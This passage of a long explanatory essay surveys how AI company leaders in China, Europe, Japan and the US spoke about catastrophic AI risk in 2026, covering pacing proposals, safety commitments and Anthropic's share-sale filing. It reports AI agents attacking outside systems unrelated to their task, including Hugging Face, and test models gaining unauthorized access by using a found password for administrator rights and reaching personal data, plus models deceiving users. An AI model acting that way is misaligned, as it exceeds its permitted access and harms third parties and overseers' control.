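Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and, Thorbecke reports, has pursued AGI since its founding in 2019. Its co-founder Tang Jie spoke about superintelligence at a conference in January 2026, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates at length. He said that computers' storage, programming and search might together exceed human abilities in some areas, and that AI might one day be conscious. He also wanted models to explain their outputs and their goals. Safety researchers want such explanations too, but Tang presented them as the next capability to build.

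Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, came closer to addressing people's fears at the same event. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he cited a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, for the argument that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, and that fear must not stop progress. But extinction would also prevent civilization from reaching that limit, so the argument works only if extinction is unlikely, and the summary gives no reason to think it is.

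In July 2026 Tang wrote to Zhipu's staff that the company would "not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications" and would spend two years on frontier research. He gave another definition of AGI, as the point at which AI captures "the aggregation of all human intelligence". *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) also reported that Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, had promised to take no salary until his company achieved AGI.

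Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. At the next conference, on 22 September 2026, he unveiled a new chip and said that machine thinking could become 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He may have been forecasting the amount of thinking that machines will do, and so the demand for the computing power that Alibaba rents out. If he meant the quality of that thinking, he was anticipating the kind of system that Amodei, ten days earlier, had asked developers to approach more slowly.

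Some of Wu's staff have sounded more cautious. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, predicted in January 2026 that AI would train AI and stressed the need for strong safety education. These remarks come from an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026), so the exact wording is uncertain.

### What the companies promised together

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed too. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, the companies promised specific actions. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks, with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

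In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and research frontier safety. These commitments are easier to keep than the Seoul ones because they set no threshold at which a company must stop. Still, they commit DeepSeek to more than Liang has promised in any of his interviews.

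A company's signature is weak evidence of what its leader believes, and it does not guarantee that the company will follow through. Mistral, the French AI company, also signed in Seoul, although its chief executive had dismissed the idea of AGI a month earlier. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates had published theirs by then, but Zhipu and Mistral had not. Naver's framework covers both loss of control and misuse.

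### Chinese replies to the calls for a slowdown

A Chinese executive would have found it hard to welcome Amodei's September 2026 call to pace AI development. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei also wanted democracies' lead over autocracies to be "as large as possible".

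The Chinese government responded within two days, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times accused the American companies of protecting their market dominance. Whatever the newspaper's motive, its reporters made a fair point in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the same companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

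A direct reply to Amodei's essay from the head of a Chinese AI company is hard to find, though one may exist in Chinese. On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, Zhipu announced that it had raised about $5 billion. It will spend about 60% of the proceeds on its next models, a "fully self-training" system and computing power, according to 罗 (2026), in *Anthropic呼吁放缓AI能力提升，奥尔特曼与马斯克罕见响应*, a Chinese business news roundup. The deal will fund the kind of self-improvement Amodei wanted to slow down, but it was not a response to him, because Zhipu must have arranged so large a deal before the essay appeared.

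Jing (2026), in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate*, described other companies also pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment. A week later, Alibaba announced a new chip and ambitious plans for new models (Deccan Chronicle, *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans*, 2026).

In December, Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reported on a forum in Hong Kong. The "leaders" in the headline were state advisers and academics, not company heads. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "Development is paramount", but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which describes loss of control. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may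 not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked strategy institute, wanted evidence and the market, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He also called for mandatory incident reporting.

### Why Chinese executives say so little

China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheap rent. Beijing has cited DeepSeek as proof that China can withstand American sanctions. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the company as partly state-owned. An executive in that position who called AI a threat to humanity would seem to be criticizing national policy.

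The Chinese government does acknowledge the dangers, however. In September 2026 it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. A company head could therefore raise any of these in the government's own terms, but would find it much harder to add that China should slow down.

Censorship probably restricts talk of extinction less than outsiders assume. Chen gave his warning at a government event. When Coxon and Amodei spoke out in September, the mainstream Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported warnings of an AI "doomsday" in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026). Unemployment may be the more sensitive subject, because citizens can blame the government for it now.

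Releasing models openly gives companies another reason to stay silent about catastrophic risk. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) called the largest open-weight model ever released. If Yang warned that his next model might help someone make a biological weapon, people would ask why he was giving it away. The commercial stakes are also rising, since Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to the Asia Society. Liang described open source in 2024 as more of a cultural choice than a commercial one.

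US export controls also give Chinese executives little reason to discuss a slowdown. Lin estimated in January that American companies had between 10 and 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and he put the chance of a Chinese company leading the field in three to five years at 20%. Chinese companies could catch up if only the Americans slowed down, but they would stay behind if everyone slowed down equally. Liang also had reason to avoid attention, because according to the leaked minutes he told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

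Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their founders' public statements now also reach investors. Promising AGI did not reliably support their share prices. On the first trading day after Tang's letter, Zhipu's shares closed almost flat during a broad fall in AI stocks, while MiniMax's fell 17% despite Yan's promise about his salary. Liang has more freedom because he put up 40% of DeepSeek's 50 billion yuan funding round himself. ChinaTalk compares him with Hassabis, who had less say over DeepMind under Google than he expected and resigned from Google in August 2026.

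### Do Chinese companies care about catastrophic risk?

Silence is weak evidence of disbelief when speaking out is risky. As an invented example, suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a chief executive fears an AI catastrophe. If fearful executives stay silent 90% of the time and unworried ones always do, the executive's silence lowers that chance only to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). In a country where fearful executives stay silent just 30% of the time, it would fall to about 23%. Outsiders should therefore infer less from Liang's silence than from that of an American executive who could speak freely.

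Seventeen Chinese companies have signed safety commitments, and DeepSeek sent a researcher to a national event to say that AI could upend society, so it is too strong to say that Chinese companies do not care about catastrophic risk. But they have given outsiders little reason to believe that fear of a catastrophe affects how fast they build. Published thresholds and test results would be better evidence than speeches, and Zhipu promised thresholds in 2024.

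Even less evidence supports the opposite claim, that Chinese executives share the fears of Amodei and Altman. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, but the government's concerns don't show what executives think. Chen's fears were mostly about work, and Yang used people's fear as an argument for continuing. None of the company leaders named above has given a numerical probability of extinction.

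### Europe and Japan

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has been openly sceptical. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. He considered the power of American AI companies over other countries' cultures a more immediate threat. In June 2025 he told The Times of London that the biggest risk was people losing skills because they relied on AI too much.

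Mensch's rejection of AGI removes only some of the reasons for concern. A model well short of AGI could still help someone make a biological weapon, so he would need a separate argument to dismiss misuse. His worry about dependence is reasonable, since a government that relies on a foreign supplier can lose access for reasons outside its control. Raising it also helps Mistral's business, because the company sells itself as the European alternative.

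Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, made a similar pitch to Europeans in Turin in October 2026, saying that open-source models were the only way for Europe to become independent in AI (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*). A European company that downloads one of Alibaba's models can keep using it whatever Alibaba or Beijing later decides, but it would still rely on Alibaba for the next version.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is far more enthusiastic about superintelligence than Mensch. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as humans could arrive within about ten years, and that he was born to make it happen. Nobody has a way to measure whether an AI is 10,000 times as intelligent as a human. SoftBank has since invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, one of the American companies whose influence Mensch fears.

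## The 2026 calls to slow down and the leaders who rejected them

The slowdown was largely Amodei's proposal, and Chinese executives had little reason to welcome it. In four long essays between January and November 2026, he went from recommending that AI companies disclose more to proposing a legal limit on how fast AI can build better AI.

### From disclosure to testing

Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", takes its title from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei called the coming years "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", Axios reported. According to Semafor, he warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. He thought democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He recommended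 chip export controls, research into safe AI and transparency rules, all of which he had asked for before. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements.

In June, Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared lawmakers to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell how, so it had supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents. Now, he wrote, "the risks are clearly here", above all in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do.

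He wanted the government to treat powerful models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft:

- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model's release if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.
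- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

This is close to the licensing plan that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 and turned against in 2025. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not think "we should get ahead of ourselves". That caution fits badly with his point about Treebeard. If Congress can take several years to act, it has to start writing rules for the most dangerous systems before those systems exist. Amodei wanted stronger measures within about three months.

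### The employees' statement and a resignation

In July, employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The number of signatures has since grown to 1,386. The signers include Amodei, Legg, Pachocki, Sutskever (who now runs Safe Superintelligence), and Shengjia Zhao (the chief scientist of Meta AI).

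The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, so someone could sign without believing it was time to do so. The request is still more specific than the 2023 extinction statement, because it names a government and a task. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

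Two Anthropic employees were blunter in September. Coxon resigned on the 8th with a public warning, and Hubinger backed him with his estimate of more than 10%. Coxon's resignation makes it less likely that he was insincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so when he wrote in his post that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he was describing the state of his own work.

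Amodei published his essay calling for pacing four days later. In it, he also announced that outside evaluators would get access to Anthropic. A company would probably need more than four days to agree on that commitment, so the essay may not have been a reply to the two men. He gave other reasons for his change of mind.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. He thought this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, so companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

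His other reason was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of more capable agents that were just as badly aligned could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet. That period ends in September 2027, but the absence of such an attack by then would not disprove his claim that one could happen. The same is true of his 2023 forecast about biological weapons. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

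He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as the research group METR, lasting access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
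3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Coordination between companies is legally harder, as Amodei acknowledged, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The companies would need the government's help to do it.

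Amodei modeled the evaluators on supervisors who work inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic could tell the public that the company had broken a promise, but could not fine it or stop a training run. This is a good objection to relying on evaluators alone, but they would still be useful, because nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing what companies are training. Amodei also wanted governments to make other companies accept evaluators.

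Amodei believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He also thought the United States would not lose its lead under coordinated pacing. But in 2025 he had hoped that export controls would give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China. A slowdown of the same length could use up all of that lead, unless the controls extended it or China slowed down as well. The international step is probably the hardest, and his plan may depend on it.

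### Would a pause have been useless in 2023?

Amodei explained why he wanted a slowdown in 2026 when he had shown no enthusiasm for the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

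He is partly right. Researchers can't learn much about how a model hides what it has done until they have a model that tries to. They now have real failures to study in the agents of 2026, and they may learn more from a month with those agents than they would have from a year with GPT-4.

But the Future of Life Institute had answered that question in the letter by proposing shared safety rules and a verifiable pause. People could have worked on both without capable agents. More than three years later, the employees who signed the July statement wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace development. In his own plan, Amodei calls for evaluators with access, common standards, legal permission to coordinate and some way to check on China. Companies and governments could have started on all of these in 2023. He also lists time for public deliberation as a benefit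 of pacing, and the public could have deliberated then too.

Amodei's written testimony from that summer is also awkward for him, because in it he accepted that testing might have to slow AI development. He did not contradict himself, since a delay caused by testing is different from a pause, but he already thought that safety could be worth some delay.

His argument about bacteria had also stopped applying well before September 2026. In February 2025, Anthropic said in its statement on the Paris summit that its research had found "significant evidence" that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways unless developers train them very carefully. Researchers could therefore study this behavior in existing models 19 months before Amodei called for more time.

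It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that if the world could slow down only once, it was right to wait, because a year of delay is probably worth more now than it was in 2023. But the pause proposed in 2023 would have caused little disruption. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the following six months anyway, and the companies had much less money at stake.

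### The Security Council and the White House

Altman replied to Amodei on X the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and promised to give independent evaluators the same access. He did not mention limits on the rate of progress, which would restrict OpenAI far more than giving evaluators access. Musk and Hassabis also backed the general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

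On 14 September, two days after the essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That made Amodei's second step look doubtful, since companies need help from Trump's government to coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei made their case to the United Nations Security Council. Altman said that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The Council was a sensible place to say so because the United States and China both have permanent seats, but either can veto binding standards it opposes.

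Amodei may have made Chinese agreement less likely. The day after the session, a freelance policy adviser pointed out in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that his September essay used the words "authoritarian", "grave danger" and "militarily existential" about China. The adviser thought it unrealistic to expect Beijing to negotiate after that. The letter also mentions a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against a common threat, though the study did not test political leaders. Diplomats do reach agreements with governments they distrust, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. But Amodei asked for both cooperation and tighter chip controls in the same essay, and a Chinese official could reasonably pay more attention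 to the controls.

On 29 September, 15 days after Trump's remark, the laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which they would "self-police". According to Amodei, it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The accord was a notable change for a president who had just spoken of a hoax, but it left enforcement to the companies. Less than two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and a voluntary accord leaves those incentives in place.

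### The proposals of 30 November

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of three laboratories spoke out within hours of one another. Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, and Altman and Brockman published a memo. Hassabis, whom VandeHei and Allen describe as DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact that humans must always control AI. Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". His view is not new, since he signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Microsoft sells AI to a very large number of businesses.

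Amodei wanted Congress to pass a law covering risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He argued, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The proposal largely answers Karpf's objection about penalties.

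He also wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state AI laws and offer voluntary arrangements instead.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

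| | Amodei's legal duties | Altman and Brockman's capability limits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An unacceptable risk to the public; capability levels that a model may pass only with matching safety and security; for the speed limit, "significantly greater capabilities" | A series of levels relative to people, the first depending on whether people can still monitor what models do |
| Measure | The company's risk assessments, plus mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license | Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, plus proof of safeguards |
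| Enforcer | The government, through a defined administrative process | None named |
| Penalty | The government can block training, internal use or release; victims can still sue | None named |

Both plans would stop a model at a given capability level until its developer had better safeguards, so they are closer on thresholds than their wording suggests. They differ most in enforcement. Constantin noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that cautious laboratories could fall behind without shared rules, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. This is a strong argument for an enforcer. It is odd that they did not propose one, given that they had suggested an international authority with inspection powers in 2023.

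Their more specific measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the text has *N* words and the model gave each correct word the probability *p*, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a probability of one in five gives a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. (Real systems predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. He published some of OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

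Unlike "AGI" or "unacceptable risk," perplexity is a number that every developer can compute. But a regulator would need to keep the test text secret, since a model trained on it will score too well. The score also leaves out much of what makes a system dangerous. A developer can take a model with a given perplexity, train it to pursue long tasks, give it tools and run thousands of copies. Pachocki's word "harness" covers all of this, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were dangerous because of what they did with their intelligence. The score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds a person, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Perplexity would work better as an early warning than as the limit itself.

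Under Amodei's speed limit, a company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later frontier models. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit does not require anyone to decide what level of intelligence is too high.

Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, so that three successive generations would take eight, four and two months to build. If researchers must wait three months before using each new model, they work at half speed for the first three months of each cycle and lose a month and a half. The cycles then take 9.5, 5.5 and 3.5 months, which makes the first 19% longer and the third 75% longer. A fixed wait therefore slows research most when it is fastest, which is when people are most likely to lose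 track of it.

The estimated effect is still modest. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives projections by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They suggest that a 60–90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The forecasters generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significant increases in capability, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

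Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. They also prefer capping the computing power used for AI research to rules that depend on judging each model's safety, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to make such judgments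 uncontroversial.

Hubinger admits that there is no plan for superintelligence, and the forecasters' plan is a more logical response to that than Amodei's. But it depends on China joining an American pause rather than taking advantage of it, and the forecasters can't show that China would join.

Even Amodei's milder plan is far from being carried out. In July, lawmakers from both parties cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In early December, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's September essay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had by then delayed training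 its next model.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He objected that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. This objection is weaker against Amodei's June proposal than against a law covering every model, because the proposal applied only above a threshold of computing power and would exempt most small models. But a generous exemption would also cover small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, so a lawmaker can't fully satisfy both Sacks and the people who worry about such models.

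### Huang, Zuckerberg and the replies to them

Jensen Huang answered the warnings with "0% chance" and advised running fast. This was consistent with his earlier statements. He had called the safety worries "made up" in September, and in June 2025 he had said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He also has a commercial interest in speed, because Nvidia sells more chips when its customers move quickly.

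People can favor developing AI quickly without believing the risk is zero. Engineers have made many products safer by selling them, watching them fail and fixing them, and a slower industry would find its failures later. If AI can cure diseases, as Amodei himself expects, a delay would also mean more deaths from them. On the earlier estimate, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who put the whole risk at half a percent could therefore reject the delay.

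An estimate of zero is much harder to defend than one of half a percent. In probability theory, new evidence changes an estimate by multiplying it, so an estimate of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Huang's estimate would therefore have to stay the same even if an agent escaped or a model helped design a weapon in a test. The argument from trial and error is also limited, because it applies only to failures that people can fix afterward, which excludes extinction and a permanent loss of control.

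Amodei's reply in November applies to pessimists as well as to Huang. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. On that view, Huang's zero and Hubinger's 10% mean little unless each speaker explains what he assumes developers will do. Running fast is also one of the choices that could raise the risk, so the advice to run fast is itself a claim about risk.

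Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown by pointing to market pressure, which can be an argument against slowing down in two ways. A company that holds back may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, so its restraint achieves little. And a company whose models misbehave will lose customers, so it has a reason to make them safe without being told to.

The argument fits his record. He had treated deception by AI systems as a distant risk, Meta had objected to California's SB 1047, and in his 2025 essay on superintelligence he presented the main choice as one between companies' products.

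The people asking for a slowdown agree with Zuckerberg that restraint by one company achieves little, and this is their main argument for common rules. The employees wrote in July that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that people must coordinate because no single actor is willing to stop. Zuckerberg would have to explain why a rule that held back all his competitors equally would not remove the pressure he describes. He could answer that the rule would not hold back China. That is a serious objection, but it concerns governments more than markets.

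The claim that customers will punish unsafe companies holds when the customers themselves are harmed. A business will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files. But the victims of a biological weapon or a cyberattack are mostly not the developer's customers, so a company can stay popular while imposing a small chance of disaster on everyone else. Economists call this an externality, and it is the usual reason for regulating pollution.

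Amodei is more open to market forces than his proposals suggest. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete on safety. To encourage it, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is therefore racing for the lead as well as on safety, and drawing its rivals into both races.

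The disagreement also exists within Meta. Zhao, the company's chief scientist, signed the employees' statement and wrote that AI "is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, also signed. Both signed as individuals, and Zuckerberg controls what Meta does, but he can't easily attribute their concern to a rival's wish to slow Meta down.

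## Anthropic's share-sale filing and the charge that warnings are marketing

In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that some people, including some of its own staff, think AI could threaten humanity's existence. The next month it sold $81.3 billion of stock, a record according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei told the audience that AI would go very differently "if we are obsessed with safety". The sale strengthened an old suspicion that company leaders warn of catastrophe because doing so is profitable.

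### What Anthropic told investors

American law requires a company to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page registration document. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the most quoted warning, a single sentence, in full. In it, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced systems could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

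The filing's warning is weaker than what Amodei says in public. Anthropic reports that other people are worried, but it gives no probability and doesn't say it shares the worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound normal.

Anthropic was more direct about nearer dangers. It wrote that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information.

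Nolan pointed to a less dramatic admission, that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. This undercuts Anthropic's 2024 request that California rely more on liability after a disaster and less on enforcement before one.

In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" and write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a franker passage where the company admits that guarding against AI's harms is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

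The founders have kept enough power to resist those incentives. In Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of shares lets them largely run the company indefinitely, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is therefore a weaker check on them than its right to choose most of the directors suggests. Their control also means they can't easily blame public shareholders if Anthropic becomes less careful.

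### Why securities law rewards long warnings

Warnings in a prospectus guard against lawsuits over omissions. They also protect its optimistic forecasts, because American courts are reluctant to call a forecast misleading when specific cautions accompany it. A company that tells investors AI may cure cancer therefore has a legal reason to tell them how AI may go wrong. Anthropic had a further reason, since its chief executive and staff had been describing the danger in public for years. An investor's lawyer could have quoted them in court if the filing had omitted that danger.

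The length of the risk section is particularly weak evidence of fear. Mills put Anthropic's at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. But the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400.

SpaceX is a better comparison because it owns xAI and was subject to the same law. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says SpaceX used about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus for risk factors, or 14%. In a September draft, Anthropic used roughly 80 of 261 pages, or 31%. Musk has warned of human extinction for longer than Anthropic has existed, yet Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a filing. AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business, which may explain some of the difference, but the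 law still left Anthropic some choice about how far to go, so its warning is slight evidence of sincerity.

### Danger as advertising

The simplest accusation is that AI companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects this idea, describes the supposed sales pitch in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) as a claim that a system capable of wiping out humanity can surely handle a customer's office work. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus did not put buyers off, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

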